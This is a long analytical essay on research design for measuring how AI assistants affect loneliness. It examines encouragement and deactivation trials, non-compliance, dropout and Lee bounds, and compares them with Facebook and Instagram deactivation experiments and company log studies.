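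Fréget and colleagues recorded the number of days on which people had personal conversations, from 0 to 28, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no measure of use has to choose a cut-off. Suppose "use" means at least 14 days. In the invented trial, 35 of every 100 people "won't do it", but 20 of those 35 might still manage eight days when asked, and become 0.05 SD lonelier. The intention-to-treat effect would then be 0.06 SD. Dividing by 0.50 would give 0.12 SD, which overstates the harm to compliers because it includes the harm to those 20 people.

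Dividing the effect by the difference in days between the groups avoids the cut-off. If the chat group averaged 18 days and the comparison group 3, an effect of 0.05 SD would average about 0.003 SD for each day that the request added. Multiplying that by 28 to estimate the effect of a full month assumes that the twenty-eighth conversation has as much effect as the first, but the UK AI Security Institute trial found that people's responses to a chatbot change a good deal over 20 sessions.

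### Were the groups still comparable at the end?

The calculation depends on random assignment, which the survey company did by computer, person by person. With more than 12,000 people, the two groups would have been very similar at the start. The main threat is dropout, and the plan allowed for 20%. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

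A pilot of that size can't rule out unequal dropout. With 500 people in each group and a fifth of them leaving, the 95% interval for the difference in dropout is about five percentage points either way. If an extra five people in a hundred left the chat group because they were too busy seeing friends most evenings, and they were 0.5 SD less lonely than the rest, the people who remained would look 0.03 SD lonelier even if the conversations had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove part of this bias. Fréget and colleagues planned to test for unequal dropout in the full trial and, as a check, to calculate bounds on how far it could have shifted the result.

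### Did the request work only through use?

The division also assumes that the request affects people only by changing whether they talk to an AI. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and it is the weakest part of this trial's calculation.

A participant might read the instructions and think every evening about what to tell the AI. They remember an argument with their sister, decide they are too tired to type, and write "no" in the log. They have not used an AI, but they have spent a few minutes brooding and perhaps felt guilty about missing a day. The comparison group also kept a log, but nobody had asked them to find something personal to talk about.

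Small effects of this kind matter because dividing by the difference in uptake magnifies them. If the request by itself made everyone 0.02 SD lonelier, only 0.03 of the 0.05 SD would have come from the conversations, and the true complier effect would be 0.06 SD instead of 0.10. With a 10-point difference in uptake, the same 0.02 SD would add 0.20 SD to the estimate. Researchers who want to use an encouragement design should therefore look for a prompt that changes use a lot but has little other effect on participants, which makes a free subscription a better choice than an instruction to examine one's worries.

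The assumption can also fail for people who would have talked to an AI anyway. If someone used to ask ChatGPT about their marriage twice a week and now does so daily because of the study, they would count as a user in either group, even though the request changed how often they used it that month.

Even if the assumption holds exactly, the complier effect combines the effects of two changes, dwelling on one's personal life every day and doing so with an AI. The dwelling could account for all of it. A diary with the same prompts might have lowered people's mood just as much, in which case the trial would provide evidence about rumination but little about AI.

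The MIT and OpenAI trial and the UK trial also assigned personal topics, and neither found clear harm from them. But they couldn't reliably detect an effect as small as 0.05 SD, and because every group had a chatbot, they also can't separate the topic's effect from the chatbot's.

Two more groups would have separated the effect of the topic from the effect of using an AI. One would write about their day, feelings and worries for a few minutes without an AI. The journal group in Li and colleagues' student experiment came close to this, but they wrote only one sentence a day, which leaves little room for brooding. The other group would use an AI every day for something impersonal, such as planning meals. If the diary writers became as lonely as the chat group and the meal planners did not, the topic would be the cause. With 12,365 people, the trial was large enough to split into four groups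 of about 3,000, although the smallest detectable difference between any two would have risen to about 0.07 SD.

### Did anyone do the opposite?

The last assumption is that the request doesn't make anyone use an AI less. It may have that effect on a few people. For example, someone who would have turned to ChatGPT after a break-up might find that having to use it every day spoils it, and stop.

People who stop talking to an AI because of the request would matter only if they were numerous or very unusual. If 55% of people start because of the request, 5% stop because of it, and talking to an AI makes everyone 0.10 SD lonelier, the formula still gives exactly 0.10. If the effect on the 5% were three times as large, the formula would give 0.08. In this trial, that is a minor concern compared with the effects of the instruction itself.

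### Relying on what people report

The researchers measured adherence only by self-report. They suggested that participants keep a daily log in a phone, calendar or notebook, and asked for the total at the end. Because the bonus did not depend on the total, participants had no financial reason to inflate it. Some may still have inflated it to look conscientious, or guessed because they had stopped keeping the log in the second week.

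If people in the chat group exaggerate their use, the complier effect looks too small, because the estimate averages the harm over some people who never had the conversations. Suppose 65% of the chat group report regular conversations but only 50% had them, while in the comparison group 15% report them and 20% had them. The apparent difference in uptake is 50 points, but the real one is 30. Dividing a harm of 0.05 SD by 0.50 gives 0.10 SD, while dividing it by the correct 0.30 gives 0.17 SD.

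There is some reason to expect the comparison group to under-report its use. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, found that making AI free raised people's interest in relational uses less than in other uses, and that people thought others were keener on relational uses than they said they were themselves. They interpret this as stigma, which leads people to understate their interest. Researchers had told the chat group to use AI, which gave that group an excuse the comparison group lacked. If stigma instead led both groups to hide the same fraction of their use, the estimate would be too high rather than too low. For example, if both groups hid a fifth of their use, a real difference of 50 points would be reported as 40, and the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.125 SD.

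None of this affects the intention-to-treat estimate, which uses only the assignment and the outcomes. That is a good reason to make it the primary result, as Fréget and colleagues did, and to treat the complier effect as a rougher estimate.

Better measurement would make the trial somewhat less realistic. People who know that researchers can read their conversations may avoid personal subjects, such as an argument with their sister. A reasonable compromise is to ask participants for the dates and lengths of their conversations without the content, or for a screenshot of the time spent in each app. Neither shows whether a conversation was personal, but both would reveal if someone who reported using the app on 25 days had opened it on only six. Zhao and colleagues went further and monitored adherence.

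### When the comparison group uses AI too

Some people in the comparison group were already talking to AI tools about their lives, and the researchers rightly let them continue. The intention-to-treat effect therefore compares a daily request with whatever French adults were doing in early 2026, rather than with no AI use.

It also makes the result hard to compare with later ones. Suppose the complier effect stays at 0.10 SD, but in two years 40% of the comparison group have regular personal conversations with an AI, compared with 70% of the chat group. The difference in uptake would fall from 50 percentage points to 30, and the intention-to-treat effect from 0.05 to 0.03 SD. A trial of the same size could easily miss the smaller effect, and a company might conclude that newer models had become harmless. Reporting uptake in both groups, defined the same way each time, guards against this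 mistake.

The complier effect excludes people who would use AI whichever group they were assigned to, and they probably differ from the compliers. CRÉDOC, a French institute that surveys living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI for relational purposes always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. Among people who reported four or five of the complaints it asked about, such as insomnia, nervousness and depression, 17% used AI this way, compared with 6% of those who reported none.

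Researchers can't identify individual compliers, but they can describe them as a group. If the request raised uptake by 60 percentage points among people who were not lonely at the start and by 40 points among an equal number of people who were lonely, 60% of the compliers were not lonely. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare the effect on people with high and low initial loneliness, so reporting uptake for each group would be a small addition.

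The French result therefore applies to people who would not otherwise talk to an AI about their lives every day, and who do so when a survey company asks. It is good evidence against recommending a daily personal chat to the general public as a remedy for loneliness. It is much weaker evidence about someone who chats with Claude most evenings by choice. That person picks the moment and the subject, and can stop when it isn't helping, so the conversations may do less harm or some good. But the person may also be lonelier to begin with and talk for an hour instead of five minutes, which could make the harm greater. A trial might be able to measure the effect on people who started long ago by asking them to stop, but it can't do so by asking other people to start.

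## The Stanford trial: asking existing users to stop

A deactivation design asks a randomly chosen group of a product's existing users to stop using it for a time. Researchers had already used this design to study social media. Between May and July 2026, Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon applied it to AI assistants. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao said that many experiments had tested what happens when people start using AI, but her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

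The 625 participants were American ChatGPT users from Prolific, an online panel. They had used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Zhao and colleagues report that 84.7% used AI mostly for productivity, and Dolan adds that only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. They balanced the groups on how much people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were.

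The comparison group kept using AI for its own purposes on 13 of the 14 days, and no participant was required to talk to a chatbot. The trial therefore compares people's real habits with the absence of those habits, which a trial that assigns conversations cannot do.

### Enforcing the break

In the French trial, researchers relied on participants' own count of the days they had followed the request. Zhao and colleagues monitored adherence with an extension for Chrome, which every participant had to use as their main browser. The extension blocked 36 websites that offer AI assistants, including every page under each address.

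Because a browser extension can't block an app on a phone, the extension also read the list of recent conversations that ChatGPT's servers send to a logged-in user. That list covers the whole account, so it included messages typed on a phone or a work computer. The extension recorded the date of the first message that broke the rules. The researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI, and counted them as non-compliant if either method revealed any use.

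This is much stronger evidence than a diary, but it has gaps. Participants could have opened Gemini or Claude on a phone, where the extension could neither block the app nor see the conversation. They could also have read an AI-written answer at the top of their search results. Participants in the 14-day group would have lost an $80 bonus if they admitted to this use, so self-reports probably missed some of it. Undetected use would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect smaller.

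Among people who filled in the final questionnaire of the two weeks, 81.4% of the 14-day group and 91.6% of the one-day group complied fully. Even one message on day 13 counted as a failure, as did daily use. Most of the 14-day group therefore used far less AI than the comparison group, and correcting for non-compliance changes little. Dividing the effect on loneliness by 0.81, as in the complier calculation for the French trial, would raise it only from 0.10 to about 0.12 SD.

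### Why the comparison group also stopped

The one-day break addresses a problem that affected the trials with word games and journals. If the comparison group had carried on as usual, its members would have known that they were not the ones giving something up. In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), the comparison group also stopped briefly, to make people less likely to give the answers they think researchers want, to keep dropout similar between the groups, and to cancel out any effect of the process of switching the product off.

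A short break also means that everyone in both groups has agreed to give up AI at the same weekly rate, so willingness to do so can't explain a difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues paid $40 a week, which came to $80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one day.

The one-day break does not make the groups' experiences equal. People who have gone without ChatGPT for two weeks know they have, and some will have read that screens are bad for them. They also received $74 more than the others, which gave them a strong reason to stay in the study. The extra money seems unlikely to make someone less lonely, though it could pay for a dinner with friends.

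### Less lonely, with no clear change in mood

At the end of the two weeks, loneliness was 0.10 SD lower in the 14-day group than in the comparison group (p = 0.03). In 11 short daily surveys over the period, the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and spending more time socialising.

These results suggest that an assistant replaces contact with other people more than it frees up time for that contact. In written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. These accounts are plausible, but the researchers had asked participants how their social interactions had changed, which encourages people to report a change. In an exploratory analysis by Zhao and colleagues, more socialising and greater satisfaction with it partly accounted for the fall in loneliness. The analysis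 can't show which came first, since feeling less lonely may also lead people to socialise more.

The trial found no significant difference in emotional state or general wellbeing. At the follow-up two weeks later, the estimates were slightly positive for both mood (0.08 SD) and wellbeing (0.07 SD). The published p-values imply an interval for mood from about 0.07 SD worse to 0.22 SD better. So the trial does not show that a break leaves mood unchanged, and an improvement as large as the fall in loneliness is well within that interval.

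Participants could use AI again after the 14 days. Two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02). This doesn't show that the effect grew, because the estimates at the end of the break and at the follow-up come from different statistical models and their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals, calculated from the p-values, run from 0.01 to 0.19 SD at the end of the break and from 0.03 to 0.30 SD at the follow-up. The 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up (0.18 SD for each), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break.

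Oddly, an effect of giving up AI lasted after people started using it again. They may still have been using it less than the comparison group, which would explain this. The 14-day group did report spending much less time on AI (a difference of 0.43 SD), but ChatGPT account data shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes.

The account data are too imprecise to prove that people misreported their use, and they don't cover other assistants. Still, people who had completed a two-week break may have wanted to believe that it had changed them. The same wish could have affected their answers about loneliness and how many people they had seen, neither of which the trial measured independently. Alternatively, use may really have returned to normal while the revived contacts lasted, because a colleague who has helped once is easier to ask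 again.

### Longer-standing users, but not heavier ones

Stopping had the same effect on loneliness however much time people said they spent with AI each day (p = 0.97). If using an assistant crowded out other people, heavier users should have gained more from stopping. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts (p = 0.02).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, so removing it has a larger effect. That fits the idea that people lose touch slowly. Minutes of use may also be a poor measure of how much human contact an assistant replaces. A programmer who spends three hours a day debugging with ChatGPT might otherwise have worked alone for four, while someone who asks it two questions a day about their garden might otherwise have phoned their father.

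But nobody randomly assigned when people started using ChatGPT. Those who opened accounts in 2023 probably differ from those who joined in 2026 in age, occupation and interest in technology, and any of these could change how a break affects them. The finding about account age is therefore weak evidence that the harm accumulates, but it is a good reason for another trial to recruit enough new and long-standing users to compare the two groups.

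### How firm is a tenth of a standard deviation?

The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of at least 0.3 SD, three times the difference they found. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.046 SD, so an estimate had to exceed about 0.09 SD to reach significance.

This makes a significant result likely to exaggerate a small effect. If two weeks without AI really lowers loneliness by 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would reach significance about one time in five, and its estimate would then be at least 0.09 SD, nearly double the true effect. If the real effect is 0.10 SD, the trial had a somewhat better than even chance of finding it. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect is small than that it is exactly 0.10 SD. It was also the only clear result among four kinds of primary outcome, so it is more likely to be a chance finding than one would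 judge from the p-value alone.

The main analysis also departed from the registered one. Zhao and colleagues had planned an analysis of covariance, which compares people's final scores after adjusting for their starting scores. They instead used a mixed-effects model that draws on all five surveys, including those on days 10, 14 and 17 (the break ended on day 21), and added demographic characteristics. The mixed-effects model is a reasonable choice because repeated measurements reduce the noise in each person's score, and people who left after the second survey still contribute data.

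A p-value of 0.03 is close enough to 0.05 that the choice of analysis could determine whether the result is statistically significant. If starting and final loneliness correlated at 0.8, the planned analysis of the 500 people who finished would have a standard error of about 0.054 SD, and the same difference of 0.10 SD would have a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers disclose the change and report that a version of the planned analysis, weighted to allow for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. They also got consistent results without the demographic characteristics. These checks make it unlikely that the statistical model created the effect, but an estimate of similar size can still be less certain.

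The trial's funding is a minor concern. An OpenAI research grant paid the participants, but the researchers state that they had already chosen to study ChatGPT and that the company had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The result is also not one that a company selling an assistant would want.

### More of the comparison group dropped out

Dropout threatens the result more than any of this. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final questionnaire, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The one-day break was meant to prevent such a gap, and it had worked better for Allcott and colleagues, whose groups' completion rates differed by only about two percentage points.

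The most likely reason is money. People in the 14-day group had $80 at stake, while the others had $5.71 plus the fees for each survey. Busy people would therefore have had more reason to stay in the 14-day group than in the comparison group. If they were busy seeing friends, the break would look beneficial even if it had no effect. If the people who left were instead depressed and isolated, the trial would understate the benefit.

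Zhao and colleagues account for dropout in two ways. Their main model uses every answer people gave before leaving, on the assumption that their later answers would have resembled those of people who stayed and had answered similarly up to that point. Their weighted analysis gives more weight to finishers whose profiles were more common among dropouts. If only half of the people with a certain profile finished, each finisher counts as two people, which restores the profile's original share of the group.

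Both methods work well if the recorded answers capture why people dropped out. They can't correct for a reason that nobody recorded, such as a relationship that began in the second week and left no time for surveys.

### Lee bounds

Another approach is to calculate how far dropout could have shifted the result in the worst case. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Applicants had been randomised, but Lee wanted to measure the programme's effect on hourly wages, which only employed people have. The programme also changed who had a job, so the employed people in the two groups were not comparable.

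The method starts with the group in which more people have a recorded outcome, here the 14-day group. It assumes that anyone who would have finished in the one-day group would also have finished in the 14-day group. Under that assumption, everyone who finished in the one-day group would have finished in either group. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) calls such people always-responders. The people who finished in the 14-day group are a mix of always-responders and people who finished only because they were assigned to that group.

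Nobody can tell who the extra people are, but their number is easy to work out:

share to trim = (0.859 − 0.743) ÷ 0.859 = 0.136

About 13.6% of the 263 finishers in the 14-day group, or 36 people, have no counterparts in the comparison group. To cover the two extremes of who these people might be, the researcher recalculates the difference first without the 36 least lonely finishers in the 14-day group, then without the 36 loneliest. The true effect on always-responders must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

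Calculating the exact bounds requires each participant's score, but a rough estimate is possible without them. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6% of people from one end moves the average of the rest by about 0.25 SD. The published difference was a fall of 0.10 SD, so the bounds would run from a fall of about 0.35 SD to a rise of about 0.15 SD.

Information from before the break can narrow the bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that a researcher can trim separately within groups of people who had similar characteristics at the start. Someone who was very lonely at both the start and the end of the study is then no longer an extreme case within their group. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the range between the bounds shrinks by two fifths.

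| Assumption about dropout | Finishers trimmed | Range using final scores only | Range also using starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer break only kept people in | 13.6% of the 14-day group | −0.35 to 0.15 SD | −0.25 to 0.05 SD |
| It kept some people in and drove others out | Up to 29.9% of the 14-day group and 18.9% of the one-day group | −0.93 to 0.73 SD | −0.60 to 0.40 SD |

Every range in the table includes zero, even before allowing for chance, so dropout alone could have produced the main result if it was extreme enough. The difference at the follow-up was larger. With starting scores and the more favourable assumption, its range would just exclude zero, running from about −0.32 to −0.01 SD.

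The bottom row of the table matters because its assumption is more realistic. Lee calls the assumption that treatment affects dropout in only one direction "fundamentally untestable", and here it is doubtful. Eighty dollars would keep many people in the trial, but two weeks without AI would drive some out, such as someone whose boss suddenly wanted a report by Friday. In *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, Okamoto (2023) notes that the bounds are often too wide to be useful even when the assumption holds, and proposes replacing that assumption with a weaker one and adding another about the shape of the scores' distribution.

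For dropout to explain the whole difference of 0.10 SD, the 36 extra people would have to be about 0.74 SD less lonely, on average, than the other finishers in their group, even after adjustment for how lonely they were at the start. People who stay in a study for $80 may differ from people who would have stayed anyway, but a gap that large is unlikely. A gap of 0.2 SD is more plausible and would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10. A break from AI probably reduces loneliness a little, but dropout makes the size of the effect less certain than the published interval suggests.

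The width of Lee bounds depends much more on the difference in dropout between the groups than on the total number of people missing. At one point in the Job Corps study, wages were missing for 54% of people, yet Lee's bounds on the wage effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%, because the programme had barely changed the share of people with jobs. A chatbot trial that lost 30% of each group could have tighter bounds than one that lost 14% of one group and 26% of the other. Paying the comparison group a larger fee for its last questionnaire would have been a cheap way to make dropout more equal.

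Trials that lose a larger share of one group than another should report such bounds next to the main result, so that readers can see which results to trust. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, does this for two tasks. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 points, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so it was harmful across the whole range. On the other, the estimate was 0.77, with bounds from −1.58 to 1.90, so the effect could have been harmful or beneficial.

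### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

The result would mean that using ChatGPT makes people 0.10 SD lonelier only if stopping exactly reversed the effects of starting, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

A two-week trial of stopping could find an effect that a two-week trial of starting would miss. Someone who starts asking ChatGPT for recipes will not lose touch with their sister that week, but they may call her less over a year as they have fewer reasons to ring. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years and then loses it needs another source of help the same day. A trial of stopping could also underestimate the effect, because the colleague they used to ask may have since left the company.

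Stopping also causes difficulties that people who never used an assistant don't face. People who have come to depend on an assistant may work more slowly and feel frustrated without it, at least until they relearn how to manage. These withdrawal effects could hide an improvement in mood during the first two weeks. Feelings of competence rose only after people got their assistants back, which fits this explanation but could equally reflect pride in having managed the break.

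Some of the extra contact in the trial may also come from the novelty of stopping. "I'm not allowed to use ChatGPT for two weeks, can you look at this?" gives people an excuse to ask for help that they wouldn't ordinarily have. Friends may also find the experiment interesting and ask how it is going. By the tenth week of a longer break, the topic would be stale, and the person would probably have found other ways to manage alone, such as search engines and instruction manuals. The gap in daily contact was still widening when the trial ended, which suggests that the novelty had not yet worn off or that a more lasting change was under way.

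Finally, each participant stopped while nearly everyone around them continued. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects could differ if many people gave up social media at once, and the same applies to AI. When one employee asks colleagues for help with a spreadsheet, they enjoy the interruption. If the whole office lost its assistants on the same day, more people would want to talk, but their colleagues would have less time to answer.

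The trial therefore estimates only how being paid to stop using ChatGPT for 14 days, rather than one day, affects loneliness at the end of the 14 days among regular users willing to stop. This is the right estimate for someone considering a break, but it is only indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to start, or for a government trying to predict how a decade of AI use will affect its citizens.

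### Who gives up AI for $40 a week

Of the 7,900 people whom Zhao and colleagues screened, 2,895 were willing to go without AI for $40 a week, and 1,250 met all the criteria for an invitation. The results therefore don't cover people who would have refused the money.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, suggest who that might be. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users of AI tools whether they would give them all up for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. Half would have accepted about $11. The mean valuation was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority valued the tools very highly, and 12% refused even $500.

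Forty dollars a week is about $174 a month, and the fitted curve implies that roughly three quarters of users would accept that amount. But frequent users and people who used AI at work wanted more money, and the Stanford trial was recruiting people who used ChatGPT every day. The question was also hypothetical, and more people may refuse when a real extension is about to block their assistant on a working day.

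The people who refused are probably those whose lives would change most if they stopped. They might include a freelance translator who can't meet deadlines without AI, a dyslexic student who relies on it to write emails, and someone who talks to it every night after a bereavement. Stopping might do them more good than it did the participants, by sending them back to other people, or they might lose a job or their only confidant. The trial doesn't show which. The people who accepted were probably short of money or already wanted to cut down, and those who wanted to cut down may have been especially ready to notice benefits.

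A higher payment would bring in more people who depend on AI, but the trial would cost more. Before randomising applicants, researchers could also ask all of them for the lowest payment they would accept to stop using AI, then check whether the effect rises or falls with that amount. If stopping reduced loneliness much more among participants who wanted $35 than among those who wanted $5, the effect might well be larger still among people who wanted $60.

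The same payment will also recruit different people as the value users place on AI changes. The median sum that Brynjolfsson and colleagues recorded had more than tripled since July 2025, when it was $3.40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, even as the number of users grew. A team that repeats the Stanford trial in 2028 and offers $40 again may recruit users who are more dependent on AI than those in Zhao's trial, or less. It should report what share of eligible people refused, so that readers can distinguish a change in AI's effect from a change in who agreed to stop.

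### Fewer people left to start

Despite these limits, stopping is becoming easier to study than starting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite survey estimates that 48% of American adults used generative AI in early 2025 and 56% did by the end of that year. Those who still don't use it are a shrinking and increasingly unusual group, and some of them have considered it and decided against it. A trial that persuaded them to start would measure the effect of AI on people who adopted it late and reluctantly.

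A deactivation trial has more possible participants as adoption grows, unlike a trial of beginners. It also reaches people whose use has become routine. Routine use matters most for public health, and no month-long trial of beginners can create it.

The weak point of this design will be enforcement. Blocking 36 websites was a reasonable way to remove AI assistants from someone's life in the summer of 2026. As companies build AI into search engines, phones, office software and customer service, blocking websites will cover less of the AI people use, and participants may sometimes break the rules without knowing it. Researchers may then have to settle for switching off one product or feature, which requires the cooperation of the company that runs it.

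## Experiments run inside the product: the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

The Stanford researchers used a browser extension to keep people off AI assistants, but it couldn't block or see every app on a phone. The company that runs a product can switch off an account on every device, and it already records how much each person uses the product. Meta gave outside academics this kind of help with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott and colleagues used it to run two experiments that were about 20 times larger than any earlier test of giving up social media. No AI company seems to have published a comparable experiment on an assistant, though a developer could run one more easily than a university could.

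### Six weeks off against one

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users through a notice at the top of their news feeds. People who would accept $25 a week to deactivate their accounts could take part. The researchers randomly assigned 27% of them to stay off for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. They made the six-week group smaller because each member cost $150 instead of $25, so a larger comparison group gave more precision for the same money. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day.

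After the election, participants rated how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Combined into one index, the answers were 0.060 SD better in the group that deactivated Facebook for six weeks than in its comparison group, and 0.041 SD better in the equivalent Instagram group. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD for Facebook. The Instagram result is less certain. Its p-value was 0.016, but it rose to 0.14 when the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had registered, nearly all of them political.

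These gains are small, equivalent to about four people in a hundred feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing about a fifth as much as psychological programmes such as mindfulness training, which improve it by 0.27 SD on average, according to a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark.

Only a very large experiment can measure an effect as small as 0.06 SD. In the seven earlier experiments that lasted at least a week, the 95% intervals averaged 0.28 SD wide, too wide to distinguish such an effect from zero. Dropout was also less of a threat than in the Stanford trial, because the groups' completion rates were very similar. The Lee bounds for the Facebook index exclude zero.

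The sample was large but not typical. Fewer than two in every thousand Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the sample to match regular users on race, party, education and use of the platform, but they could not weight for willingness to leave it. A break may also have helped more than it would in a quiet month, because the comparison groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before it. The effects were not significantly larger among politically active people, which is some evidence against this.

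### What the usage records added

Because Meta recorded use directly, Allcott and colleagues could treat compliance as a matter of degree:

compliance = 1 − (share of days a person used the platform ÷ average share in the comparison group)

People in the comparison groups used their platform on about 90% of days. Someone in a six-week group who used it on 9% of days would score 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 0.9, and someone who never used it would score 1. This score avoids the arbitrary cut-off between users and non-users that the French trial would need, but a day when someone glanced at five posts still counts the same as a day with two hours of scrolling.

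More than a quarter of participants also provided usable records of the time they spent in other apps. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less a day and spent all of that time in other apps. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time in apps fell by only nine minutes. The experiments therefore mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps.

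An earlier experiment had suggested a larger change in how people spent their time. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned 580 people to leave Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others. According to the summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), people who left socialised more with family and friends, watched more television, reported higher wellbeing and used Facebook less afterwards. Those participants estimated their own offline time and may have overestimated it. Alternatively, the change may have been smaller in autumn 2020 because people had fewer places to go during the pandemic.

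A developer studying an assistant would need similar records from outside its own product. OpenAI can tell from its logs that someone has stopped using ChatGPT, but not whether they have moved to Gemini.

### Do short breaks measure withdrawal?

Withdrawal could hide the benefit of giving up social media or AI assistants. A one-week trial might consist largely of the early period when people feel restless and out of touch.

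The questions in the 2020 experiments happened to exclude most of this period. A participant who answered on 4 November, the day the break ended, was describing the four weeks since 7 October, when the break was already two weeks old. Late answers create a different problem, because someone who replied on 18 November was describing two weeks off the platform and two weeks back on it.

If withdrawal dominated the first week, one-week breaks should make people feel worse. Among the seven earlier experiments, the smallest and largest estimates both came from one-week breaks, and both were improvements, of 0.02 SD among 151 people and 0.47 SD among 140. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results give the withdrawal explanation little support. A better test would randomly assign people to breaks of one, three or six weeks and survey everyone every few days to detect any early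 dip or later gain.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that stopping social media is not the reverse of starting it. Critics worry about teenagers who join along with everyone they know and stay for years. In Felton's example, a girl called Alice has spent two years comparing herself with people online. Three weeks away may not break that habit, and her friends carry on as before. Small effects from short breaks are therefore compatible with either large or small effects from mass adoption. This makes the small effects less reassuring, but it is not evidence of harm.

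Felton recommends cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups of people who know each other to the same condition. For example, a university could give an assistant to every student in some halls of residence a year before the other halls. A student who then asked fewer classmates for help would live among others doing the same.

Facebook's early history comes close to this. The company opened the site to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin later used the staggered dates to estimate its effect. Allcott and colleagues report that mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. That estimate is for joining Facebook, with whole campuses gaining access at once. However, Facebook did not randomize the order of colleges, and the site had no news feed then.

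### Logs and surveys without an experiment

AI companies' published research on their own users has mostly been observational. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of feelings and behaviors such as loneliness, dependence and affection, without anyone reading the conversations. They also collected 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

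Logs can show how much behaviour varies between users. Most heavy users triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. Over the following weeks, emotional content stayed level or declined for most people and rose for a small number. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

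Logs can be misleading about whether voice draws people into emotional talk. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned voice or text in the joint trial with MIT, they found no clear sign that voice had this effect. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

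Only 981 of the trial's 2,539 recruits completed it. Company logs don't share this weakness because they still cover people who ignore every questionnaire, provided those people keep using the product.

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage logs (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI, including how deliberately they used it, than to how much they used it. This fits other evidence that time spent is a poor measure of how an assistant affects someone. But people whose lives are going well may describe most of their habits as deliberate, and people who are struggling may drift into using Claude as they drift into other things. To test whether deliberate use helps, Anthropic could ask a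 randomly chosen group of users what they want from a session before it begins.

Following the same people over time does not remove the problem either. Allcott and colleagues applied standard observational methods, including ones that track changes within each person, to their own Facebook and Instagram data. The results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

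### Randomising a feature

A developer can randomise parts of an assistant without asking anyone to stop using it. In a holdout, the developer releases a feature such as memory to nearly everyone but withholds it from a random few per cent of users for, say, a year. The difference in loneliness between the two groups at the end is the effect of having the feature available, including the effect of any extra use it causes.

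A staggered release gives everyone the feature, but in random order. If a company adds a tenth of its users each week, half have the feature after five weeks, and the other half serve as the comparison group. Nobody waits more than ten weeks, but by then there is no comparison group left, so measuring slow changes in friendships would also require a holdout.

OpenAI missed an opportunity for such a test with ChatGPT's break reminders, which began appearing during long sessions on 4 August 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, 2025). A writer at 9to5Mac (2025) was doubtful, "without seeing actual data", that they would work. OpenAI could have produced that data by withholding the reminders from a random group.

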